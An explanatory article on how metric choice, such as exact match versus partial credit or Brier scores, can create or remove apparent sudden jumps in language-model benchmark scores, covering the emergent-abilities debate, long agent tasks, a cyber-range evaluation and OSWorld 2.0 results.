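# How Metric Choice and Measurement Validity Create or Remove Apparent Jumps in AI Benchmark Scores

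## Benchmark scores and the claim that abilities appear suddenly

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use benchmarks to compare models and to track progress as models grow. On most benchmarks, larger models do somewhat better than smaller ones. On some, scores have stayed near zero or the level of guessing through a series of models, then risen steeply with the next. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about what such a jump means. It may reflect a change in what the models can do, or it may come from how testers scored the models' outputs, in which case a different score computed from the same outputs would have risen gradually.

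### From one sum to a scaling curve

An addition benchmark might contain several hundred questions, one of which is "What is 4237 + 5487?" The correct answer is 9724. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For simplicity, this example assumes that each digit is one token and that the model always writes the most probable digit.

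A metric is the rule that turns a model's output into a number. Suppose the model writes 2724, and three of the four digits are correct. Exact match gives 1 only if the whole answer is right, so this answer scores 0. A partial-credit metric that counts correct digits gives it 0.75. The benchmark score is usually the average over all items.

Both of those metrics use only the written answer, whereas the loss uses the model's probabilities. It is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. For example, three models of increasing size might all get the last three digits right and differ only on the first, where the correct digit is 9. If the small model gives the 9 a probability of 0.05, the middle one 0.40 and the large one 0.55, their losses on that digit, using natural logarithms, are 3.00, 0.92 and 0.60. If the small and middle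 models both give 2 a higher probability than 9, both write 2724 and score 0 on exact match, although the loss on that digit falls by more than two thirds between them. Between the middle and large models, the loss falls by only 0.32, but exact match rises from 0 to 1.

A scaling curve plots a metric against model scale. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). The scale axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal multiples.

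### The 2022 claim

The debate began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected results from several families of language models. Earlier researchers had found that loss fell regularly with scale over more than seven orders of magnitude, but scores on particular tasks did not always follow the same pattern. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a scaling curve, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and is well above chance afterwards. They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and compared the change to a phase transition. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and added that risks might emerge in the same way.

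One of Wei and colleagues' cases was an arithmetic task that asked for three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. It came from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers had compiled, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. GPT-3, OpenAI's model family of 2020, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute before its score jumped. Wei and colleagues put the jump at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters to make the same jump.

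*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracy figures for three-digit addition alone, taken from earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues. Accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In these figures, accuracy starts to rise at 13 billion parameters, but most of the increase comes between 13 billion and 175 billion.

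MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was another case. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² FLOP (roughly 10 billion parameters) scored no better than guessing. Versions trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP (70 to 280 billion parameters) scored substantially better.

Wei and colleagues had themselves considered that the metric might cause the jumps. They wrote that scoring long answers by exact match can make many small improvements look like one sudden one, and that crediting only the final answer to a multi-step problem may do the same. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Three BIG-Bench tasks that ask for written answers also kept their jumps under every metric the benchmark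 supplied, including some that give partial credit.

They also looked at the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss fell even where the score was flat, so the smaller models were improving in a way that the score didn't measure. On the three tasks with written answers, LaMDA models below about 10²² FLOP got nearly everything wrong, but their loss still improved with size, much as the middle model above improves on the digit 9 without earning a point. On the three classification tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options diverged at a certain scale, and accuracy rose there.

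This finding weakens the idea that models learn nothing below the threshold. But scoring alone does not explain the jump, because on the written-answer tasks the loss curve also had an "elbow", a change in its rate of improvement, at the scale where the score began to rise sharply. Wei and colleagues said that the loss analysis did not explain the jumps or let them predict where one would occur.

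These thresholds are dated because they reflect models from the early 2020s and the data and methods used to build them. Even in 2022, they varied between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, stayed near random, while a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance. The threshold of 13 billion parameters for addition therefore applies to GPT-3 and is little guide to the size other models need. The definition, however, is still in use. Berti and colleagues describe it as the one most used in the academic literature, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, with the caveat that other researchers contest the suddenness.

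### A formula for flagging jumps

To decide which BIG-Bench tasks counted as emergent, two of the 2022 paper's authors sorted them by hand, and they conceded that "near-random" has no objective boundary. The BIG-Bench researchers had proposed a formula instead, which they called breakthroughness. Write y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the scores of n models in order of size. Then

B = s × (max y − min y) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

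The numerator is the range of the scores. The denominator is the square root of the median squared difference in score between each model and the next, which gives the size of a typical step. The sign s is +1 if the model with the best score is larger than the model with the worst score, and −1 if it is smaller.

Here are two invented series of five models with the same range.

| Series | Scores (%) | Steps | Range | Typical step | B |
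|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Sudden | 1, 3, 5, 7, 81 | 2, 2, 2, 74 | 80 | 2 | 40 |

The squared steps of the sudden series are 4, 4, 4 and 5,476. Their median is 4, so the one huge step has no effect on the denominator. BIG-Bench paired this formula with linearity, which uses the mean of the squared steps where breakthroughness uses the median. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives both formulas. For the sudden series, the mean is 1,372 and its square root is about 37, which gives a linearity of 2.2. The steady series scores 4 on both measures.

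The formula is useful for searching hundreds of curves, but it is very sensitive to small changes among the lowest scores. Changing the sudden series to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 81 shrinks the typical step to 0.5 and raises B from 40 to 160, though hardly anyone would notice the difference on a chart. This sensitivity matters once someone sets a cut-off. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produces the jumps, used the formula to search BIG-Bench for them. According to Berti and colleagues, the search used a cut-off of 100, which the first version of the sudden series fails and the second passes. Berti and colleagues find this cut-off too strict. They point to four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90, where B is only 8.5 even though the last step is 70 points, and they would also count B values between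 20 and 100 as possible jumps.

Another weakness is that the formula uses only the order of the models' sizes. A 70-point step between two models counts the same whether the larger is twice or forty times the size of the smaller.

### What "discontinuity" can mean

People who call a scaling curve discontinuous may mean that it has a mathematical break, that it rises steeply between the particular models tested, or that extrapolation failed to predict the result.

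A function has a break at a point if its values do not approach its value there as the input approaches that point. Nobody can observe a break in a scaling curve, because laboratories train only a handful of model sizes, and one can draw a smooth curve through any handful of points at different sizes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the break as something that can appear in an idealised limit, where the rise in a smooth curve narrows as some quantity grows and becomes a step only at infinity. For example, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − c))) has no break at any finite s, but its climb from 10% to 90% spans about 4.4/s on the horizontal axis, which is 0.44 when s is 10 and 0.0044 when s is 1,000. An experimenter can hope to estimate the width of a scaling curve's climb.

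Data can show a steep rise between neighbouring models, but the spacing of the models affects how steep it looks. Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of GPT-3. Up to 13 billion parameters, each is less than three times as large as the one before. The next, at 175 billion, is more than thirteen times as large, and accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% across that gap. For Gopher, the list goes from 7.1 billion parameters straight to 280 billion, a roughly 43-fold increase in training compute. The published points are consistent with MMLU accuracy either climbing evenly through the missing sizes or jumping somewhere among them. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) states that its method can classify emergence only for the model sizes it analysed, and that a new model of intermediate size could change the result. Zhao and colleagues also observe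 that each point on such a curve usually represents a single training run, so chance in that run can affect the curve's shape.

When an extrapolation fails, the failure reflects the forecast as well as the model. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a benchmark that tests the meanings of words. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance on it after seeing one worked example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and without the major changes they had proposed, later scored above chance, so extending the flat trend in GPT-3's scores would have given a wrong prediction.

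A rise in scores can be steep without being surprising, because a forecaster who knows the shape of the curve can predict it. A gentle rise can also surprise people if it follows a long flat stretch. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore list sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties of emergent abilities. The 2022 definition combines the two. It describes an ability that is absent in small models and present in large ones, and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolation. That inference holds if the forecaster only extends the curve of the same score, but other evidence, such as the loss, may still allow a forecast.

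Scores from a finite set of models can show a steep rise or a departure from an extrapolated trend, but they cannot prove a mathematical discontinuity. Here, "jump" means a steep rise, in which the score changes much more between two neighbouring tested models than it did between earlier ones.

### The metric and the ability

Interpreting a jump in this sense requires knowing how the metric scores the model's output. In the sum above, the probabilities improved from each model to the next, but the three exact-match scores were 0, 0 and 1. Some metrics show gradual improvement as it happens, while others show no change until the answer reaches a threshold.

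The other question is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A smoother metric doesn't guarantee it. Schaeffer and colleagues smoothed GPT-3's arithmetic curves by counting how many tokens of the answer were wrong. Berti and colleagues object that 2724 is only one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. Jason Wei's reply, as Nautilus reported it, was that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is a reasonable defence of exact match as a measure of how often a model gets sums right, but it doesn't show whether anything abrupt happened inside the model.

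Multiple-choice exams have validity problems too. A good MMLU score requires both knowledge of the subject and an answer in the required format, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a score at the floor could mean that a model lacks the knowledge or fails to follow the format. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better overall, so high scores also need careful interpretation.

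## Scoring that requires every step to be right

In the addition example, exact match counted an answer as wrong unless all four digits were correct, so most of the models' improvement did not show up in their scores. The effect grows with the length of the answer because each extra token is another chance for an error. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in a short derivation how a smooth improvement in a model's predictions produces a steep rise in its score, then tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic, published BIG-Bench results and image networks. The same reasoning applies to the long computer tasks now used to test AI agents, where one wrong step out of hundreds can make the whole attempt count as a failure.

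### From a regular loss to a steep score

The derivation begins with a family of models that differ in size. It assumes that their loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The constant c is the model size at which the loss equals 1, and α sets how fast the loss falls. If α is −0.6, for example, a model ten times larger has about a quarter of the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a power law because many earlier studies had found one in the loss on test data, but they use it only as an illustration, and their argument depends only on the loss falling smoothly.

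Since the loss is a negative logarithm, reversing it gives the probability of getting a token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, (N/c)^α shrinks towards 0 and p climbs towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the scorer accepts it only if all of them are right. If every token has the same chance of being right, and an error at one has no bearing on the others, the chances multiply:

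exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

A more lenient scorer could count the wrong tokens instead. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average number of errors is

wrong tokens(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

Both scores depend on the same p. Raising p by 0.01 reduces the count of wrong tokens by 0.01 × L, whether the model was poor or excellent before. How much the same increase raises the exact-match score depends heavily on how reliable the model already is. The table gives the numbers for a 20-step task, with a 5-step task for comparison.

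| Success at each step | Average wrong steps out of 20 | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 95% | 82% |

On a 20-step task, raising per-step reliability (p) from 0.80 to 0.90 prevents two errors per task and adds 11 points to the exact-match score, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents less than one error and adds 46 points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the slope of exact match against p as L × p^(L−1), where L is the number of steps. For 20 steps, one extra percentage point of reliability adds about 0.3 points of exact match when p is 0.80 and about 17 points when p is 0.99.

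The curve is steep but has no break, and it looks much more gradual on a logarithmic vertical axis. The logarithm of the exact-match formula is −L × loss, so on that axis the curve is the loss curve turned upside down and stretched vertically by a factor of L. The rise from 1% to 12%, which is easy to miss on a linear axis, takes up more height on a logarithmic one than the rise from 12% to 82%.

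Some critics had blamed the jumps on the logarithmic scale of the horizontal axis, a separate issue from scoring. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, his 2023 reply to several objections, Wei replotted one of the 2022 curves on a linear scale, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

### What a longer answer changes

Doubling L has the same effect on exact match as doubling the loss, so with α at −0.6, a model must be about 3.2 times as large to reach the same score. On a logarithmic size axis, the whole curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. A longer answer extends the flat stretch before the rise, but at this α, going from 10% to 90% takes a roughly 170-fold increase in parameters at any length. For the score to rise that much between two neighbouring models, either the loss on the answer's tokens must fall fast or the models must be far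 apart in size.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive a similar shift for answers with several fields that must all be correct. An answer with k fields needs k^(1/α) times the scale of an answer with one field, where α here is a positive number that measures how fast the model's uncertainty shrinks. If α is 0.6, four fields need about ten times the scale of one. They also tested a panel of weak and mid-range current language models on a benchmark with multi-field answers. Exact match stayed near zero for all but one system, while a graded score rose smoothly across the panel.

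GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition offer a rough check of the original formula. If exact match equals exp(−L × loss), the total loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the accuracy. Accuracy was 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, which gives total losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law through the first two losses has an exponent of about −0.78, and extending it to 175 billion parameters gives an accuracy of about 72%. So a steady fall in loss would account for most of the jump to 80%.

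That calculation is fragile because it depends on the smallest model's accuracy, which is very low. A true accuracy of 0.5% would give a forecast of 81% for the largest model, while 1.5% would give 63%. A power law can also be fitted to any two falling values, so the fit is not evidence that the loss on these sums followed one. The studies that inspired the derivation measured loss on general test data, and loss on the tokens of an arithmetic answer may not follow the same law.

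### Errors that cluster

Multiplying the chances of getting each token right assumes that errors at different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that this assumption is false, but defend using it on the grounds that the resulting curves resemble the published jumps. Zhao and Ren avoid the assumption by defining q as the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of completing r steps is then q^r, provided that q is the same at every step.

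A partial-credit score usually measures the share of tokens that are right across all answers, including tokens in answers that have already gone wrong. That share doesn't determine exact match. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 20 tokens each and gets 95% of the tokens right, which leaves 100 wrong tokens. If every answer contains one wrong token, exact match is 0%. If all the wrong tokens are in the same five answers, exact match is 95%. If errors are independent, it would be about 36%. Two models with the same partial credit can have very different exact-match scores, and a change in how errors cluster can change exact match while partial credit stays the same.

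### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues' central experiment used the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers scored the same outputs twice.

Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The other metric was token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The paper describes this distance as shrinking smoothly and predictably as the models grew. Both metrics scored the same answers, so any difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring. This is the design's main strength, because changing the prompt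 or the task along with the metric would have made it impossible to separate their effects.

Answer length affected scores roughly as the formulas predict. As answers grew from one digit to five, exact-match accuracy fell approximately geometrically, while edit distance increased almost in proportion to length. On an enlarged test set, even the smaller models scored above chance.

Berti and colleagues dispute that the jumps went away. They point to irregularities in the edit-distance curves for several answer lengths, in both multiplication and addition. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the chart for the enlarged test set. On that chart, accuracy for answers of three to five digits still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, and they ask why this should not count as a jump. Finally, they criticize Schaeffer and colleagues for claiming a "qualitative"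 match between the formula and the data without giving error bounds or a statistical test.

The objection that exact match remains steep on an ordinary axis is correct. The formula predicts this steepness, so it doesn't count against the explanation, though it does count against saying that the jump "evaporated" under exact match. The objection about smoothness is more serious because there are only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. Edit distance makes the change across that gap look much less dramatic, but it cannot show that the improvement was smooth within it.

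### Counting jumps across BIG-Bench

Most of the other model families with reported jumps were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published scores. They reasoned that a real change in a model should appear under every reasonable metric, so a jump that appeared only under certain metrics would suggest an artefact of scoring. The breakthroughness formula flagged possible jumps under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Since a high value only suggests a jump, they also checked a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand. The jumps on that list occurred under only four metrics.

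More than 92% of the jumps on the hand-made list came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves.

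The 92% figure supports their view, but less strongly than it appears to. It is the share of jumps that occur under those two metrics, so its meaning depends on how many BIG-Bench curves use them. If most curves did, most jumps would occur under them even if the choice of metric made no difference. The list of 39 also includes several scores for gender bias and one for fairness, and there is little reason to expect a new ability in arithmetic, for example, to appear in those.

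Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and anyone who searches that many combinations will probably find a few odd curves. They put the total at around a million. Their own figures multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough for their argument to hold.

### Making jumps in image networks

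Schaeffer and colleagues used a harsh metric to create a jump on purpose in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. As the narrow layer widened, the average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the scores stayed low until the networks reached some size and then climbed sharply.

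They also tried all-or-nothing scoring on sequences of images. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. When a sequence counted as correct only if the network classified every character in it correctly, the curve resembled a published jump on MMLU.

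A third set of networks, convolutional ones trained on handwritten digits, gave a similar result. Multiplying accuracies is better justified here than it is for tokens, because the digits in a set are independent of one another. A network that classifies 90% of digits correctly gets all of a random set of ten right about 35% of the time, while one that classifies 99% correctly does so about 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the effect is stronger when they test only a few sizes of network.

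Grouping the images differently changed nothing inside these networks, so the jumps are artefacts of the scoring. The experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### When exact match is what users want

Wei accepted in his reply that some jumps under exact match become gradual curves under another metric, but he denied that this makes the jumps unimportant. If someone asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but he saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. He added that researchers work to raise whatever score they report, so the score should reward the behaviour people care about.

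Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this, listing as a limitation that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They say they know of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds. For example, an editor may be happy with a translation that needs one correction, but an accountant may have no use for a sum with one wrong digit. If users need every step to be right, the steep curve accurately shows how quickly a model became useful to them.

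Wei's other objection is to the derivation's premise that the loss falls smoothly. The 2022 analysis had found bends in the loss on written-answer tasks, and any such bend also shows up in exact-match scores. Wei's example is transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, a BIG-Bench task in which the model writes words as phonetic symbols and the loss has a large kink. On a modified arithmetic task, by contrast, the loss was slightly smoother. The power-of-L argument therefore fits some tasks better than others, and finding out which ones requires checking the loss on each task.

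### Long tasks for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, clicking buttons or running programs. Its tasks can have hundreds of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, applied the same formula to them, with steps in place of tokens. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Solving for t gives the length of task that it completes with probability s:

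t = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, rounding up gives 7 steps when p is 0.90, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to the score on single steps and makes the manageable task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of short tasks can create an illusion of slowing progress. This is the reverse of the worry about jumps, although it comes from the same equation. (Time horizons, which measure task length in human working time, rest on a related idea.)

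The researchers tested the formula on a task whose individual steps were almost trivial. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when every total so far had to be right, even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

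The models' reliability was therefore not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was below its starting value, which suggests that the models had difficulty with long inputs. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. They call this second effect self-conditioning. It persisted in models with over 200 billion parameters, even though those models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors.

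Self-conditioning affects partial credit more than exact match, because a task fails exact match at the first error, while every later error still lowers the partial-credit score. Self-conditioning adds errors to runs that have already failed under exact match, which is one way it can produce the clustering described above.

Versions of Qwen3 that write out intermediate reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude 4 Sonnet would be about 99.95% reliable per step and GPT-5 about 99.99%, a difference that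 would be almost invisible in a test of single steps.

The task leaves out real agents' ability to notice and undo mistakes. An agent that recovers from errors will complete more long tasks than p^t predicts. The researchers acknowledge that their strict metric gives no credit for such recovery.

### Half the steps, none of the tasks

Cybersecurity tests from 2026 show how much the two kinds of score can differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

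Between these two models, the rate of full completions rose from 0% to 30%, while the average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%. Anyone who tracked only full completions would have recorded zero for every model before Mythos Preview, including one that typically got halfway. But for a company whose network is at risk, an attack that stops halfway is very different from one that takes over the whole network, and the average obscures that difference.

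The power-of-L formula fits these results only loosely. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 21% of its attempts, and one that averages 22 would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos Preview finished 30%. Ten attempts per model are too few to rule out the simple version, but both models finished fewer attempts than it predicts, which would happen if the later steps were harder than the earlier ones.

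Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder put its average at around 22 steps, level with Mythos Preview. By May 2026, the figures were 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. All of these attempts were on a network without active defenders, so the scores don't measure success against a well-protected one.

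### Full and partial scores in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a benchmark of 108 office and computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The first version of OSWorld had much shorter tasks and marked each one as a pass or a fail. The researchers found that too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that does nothing and one that misses one final check both get zero. They now test the end result of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints.

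This yields two scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that a task counts towards the binary score only if the agent earns full marks on it, while the partial score is the average mark over all 108 tasks. The table shows each model's best result with a limit of 500 steps. The first three models could take several actions per step, and the others took one.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
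|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

From Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the partial score rises by about a third and the number of completed tasks more than doubles, which is the pattern the derivation predicts. But the two scores do not always rank the models in the same order. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. No formula that converts one score into the other could reproduce this difference in ranking, whatever the value of L.

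The independence assumption also fails badly here. If an agent had an independent 0.548 probability of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. Opus 4.8 completed about one in five, so its successes must cluster heavily, with full marks on some tasks and very few on others. An analysis of the agents' behaviour fits this picture. In the runs it covered, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, yet Opus 4.7 completed tasks more often.

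Completion rates still fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so the agents were still doing much of the work.

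Partial credit requires someone to decide what deserves it. Wei's objection that such rules are arbitrary applies more strongly to an expense claim than to an arithmetic problem. The OSWorld 2.0 team had people solve the tasks independently to check that the checkpoints covered the main work with sensible weights, and used AI models as judges for about 12% of the total marks. They also searched for ways to earn marks without doing the task. For example, one task requires the shortest walking route, but a checker that examines only the stops would also give credit for a driving route.

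## Multiple-choice tests: the best-option rule and the answer format

The power-of-L formula applies to long answers, so it can't explain the jumps on MMLU, where the whole answer is one letter. But multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold, because a model earns a point only if it ranks the correct option above every wrong one. The answer format can also cause a jump, since a model's knowledge can't raise its score until the model has learned to answer with a letter.

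### From probabilities to a point

Testers ask multiple-choice questions in two main formats. In a cloze test, the prompt gives the question without the options, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation. In the lettered format, which is standard for MMLU, the prompt also lists the options, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.

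Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break the scoring into steps. It starts with p(correct), the probability of the correct option, which is again exp(−loss). This probability is relative to everything the model could have written. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

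share(correct) = p(correct) / (sum of p over the listed options)

The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. The item scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark's accuracy is the average score over all items.

Here is an invented item with four options, answered by two models of different sizes.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.20 | 0.28 |
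| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Probabilities of the other two options | 0.18 and 0.16 | 0.14 and 0.12 |
| Total for the four options | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of the correct option | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Share of the strongest wrong option | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Score | 0 | 1 |

The loss on the correct option falls modestly, from 1.61 to 1.27, but the score goes from 0 to 1 because the correct option's probability of 0.28 is higher than the strongest wrong option's 0.26. A rise from 0.20 to only 0.25 would have left the score at 0, and a further rise from 0.28 to 0.90 would leave it at 1. The score depends just as much on the wrong options. If the strongest one had risen to 0.30 in the larger model, that model would have scored 0 despite the same improvement on the correct option.

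The best-option rule makes scores on single items jump, but that is not enough to make a benchmark score jump. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, so one item flipping from wrong to right adds about 0.007 percentage points. If different items flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The average jumps only if a large share of the items flip between the same two models, and nothing in the best-option rule would make them do so.

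### The Brier score and its baseline

The Brier score uses the model's share for every option, not just the option with the largest share. For each option, the tester takes the difference between the model's share and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and squares it, then adds up the squares. Scores range from 0 for a model that is certain and right to 2 for one that is certain and wrong. In the example above, the score improves moderately, from 0.76 to 0.58, while accuracy reverses completely.

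LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 analysis. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model understands the questions better.

They compare two models whose answers don't depend on the question. One always puts all its probability on A. Correct answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so this model scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. The other gives every option 0.25 and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. If a family of models moved gradually from the first pattern to the second as it grew, its Brier score would fall smoothly by half, even though none of the models had learned to answer any of the questions.

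Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the guessing baseline for four options, or 1 − 1/k for k options, and count only scores below the baseline as progress. They checked this on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using models they had trained themselves. The Brier score fell early in training but was no better than guessing until the loss reached a certain level, after which accuracy improved too.

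Du and colleagues also reinterpret the 2023 result. They find that only the largest LaMDA model beats the guessing baseline on the four rescored BIG-Bench tasks, which have between two and five options. On this reading, the smooth curves mostly show models becoming less confident in wrong answers, and the jump above guessing still comes only with the largest model. This reading depends on their assumption that the 2023 paper divided each Brier score by the number of options. They assume this because the smallest model's score of 0.25 on a task about Swahili proverbs would otherwise be far too good.

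The baseline is a useful correction, but a score worse than 0.75 doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. A model that always puts all its probability on one letter and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That is much worse than uniform guessing, yet its accuracy is well above 25%. Overconfidence can therefore hide knowledge in a Brier score, and a model can improve its score by becoming less confident without knowing any more. In Du and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was also at chance, so the two metrics agreed.

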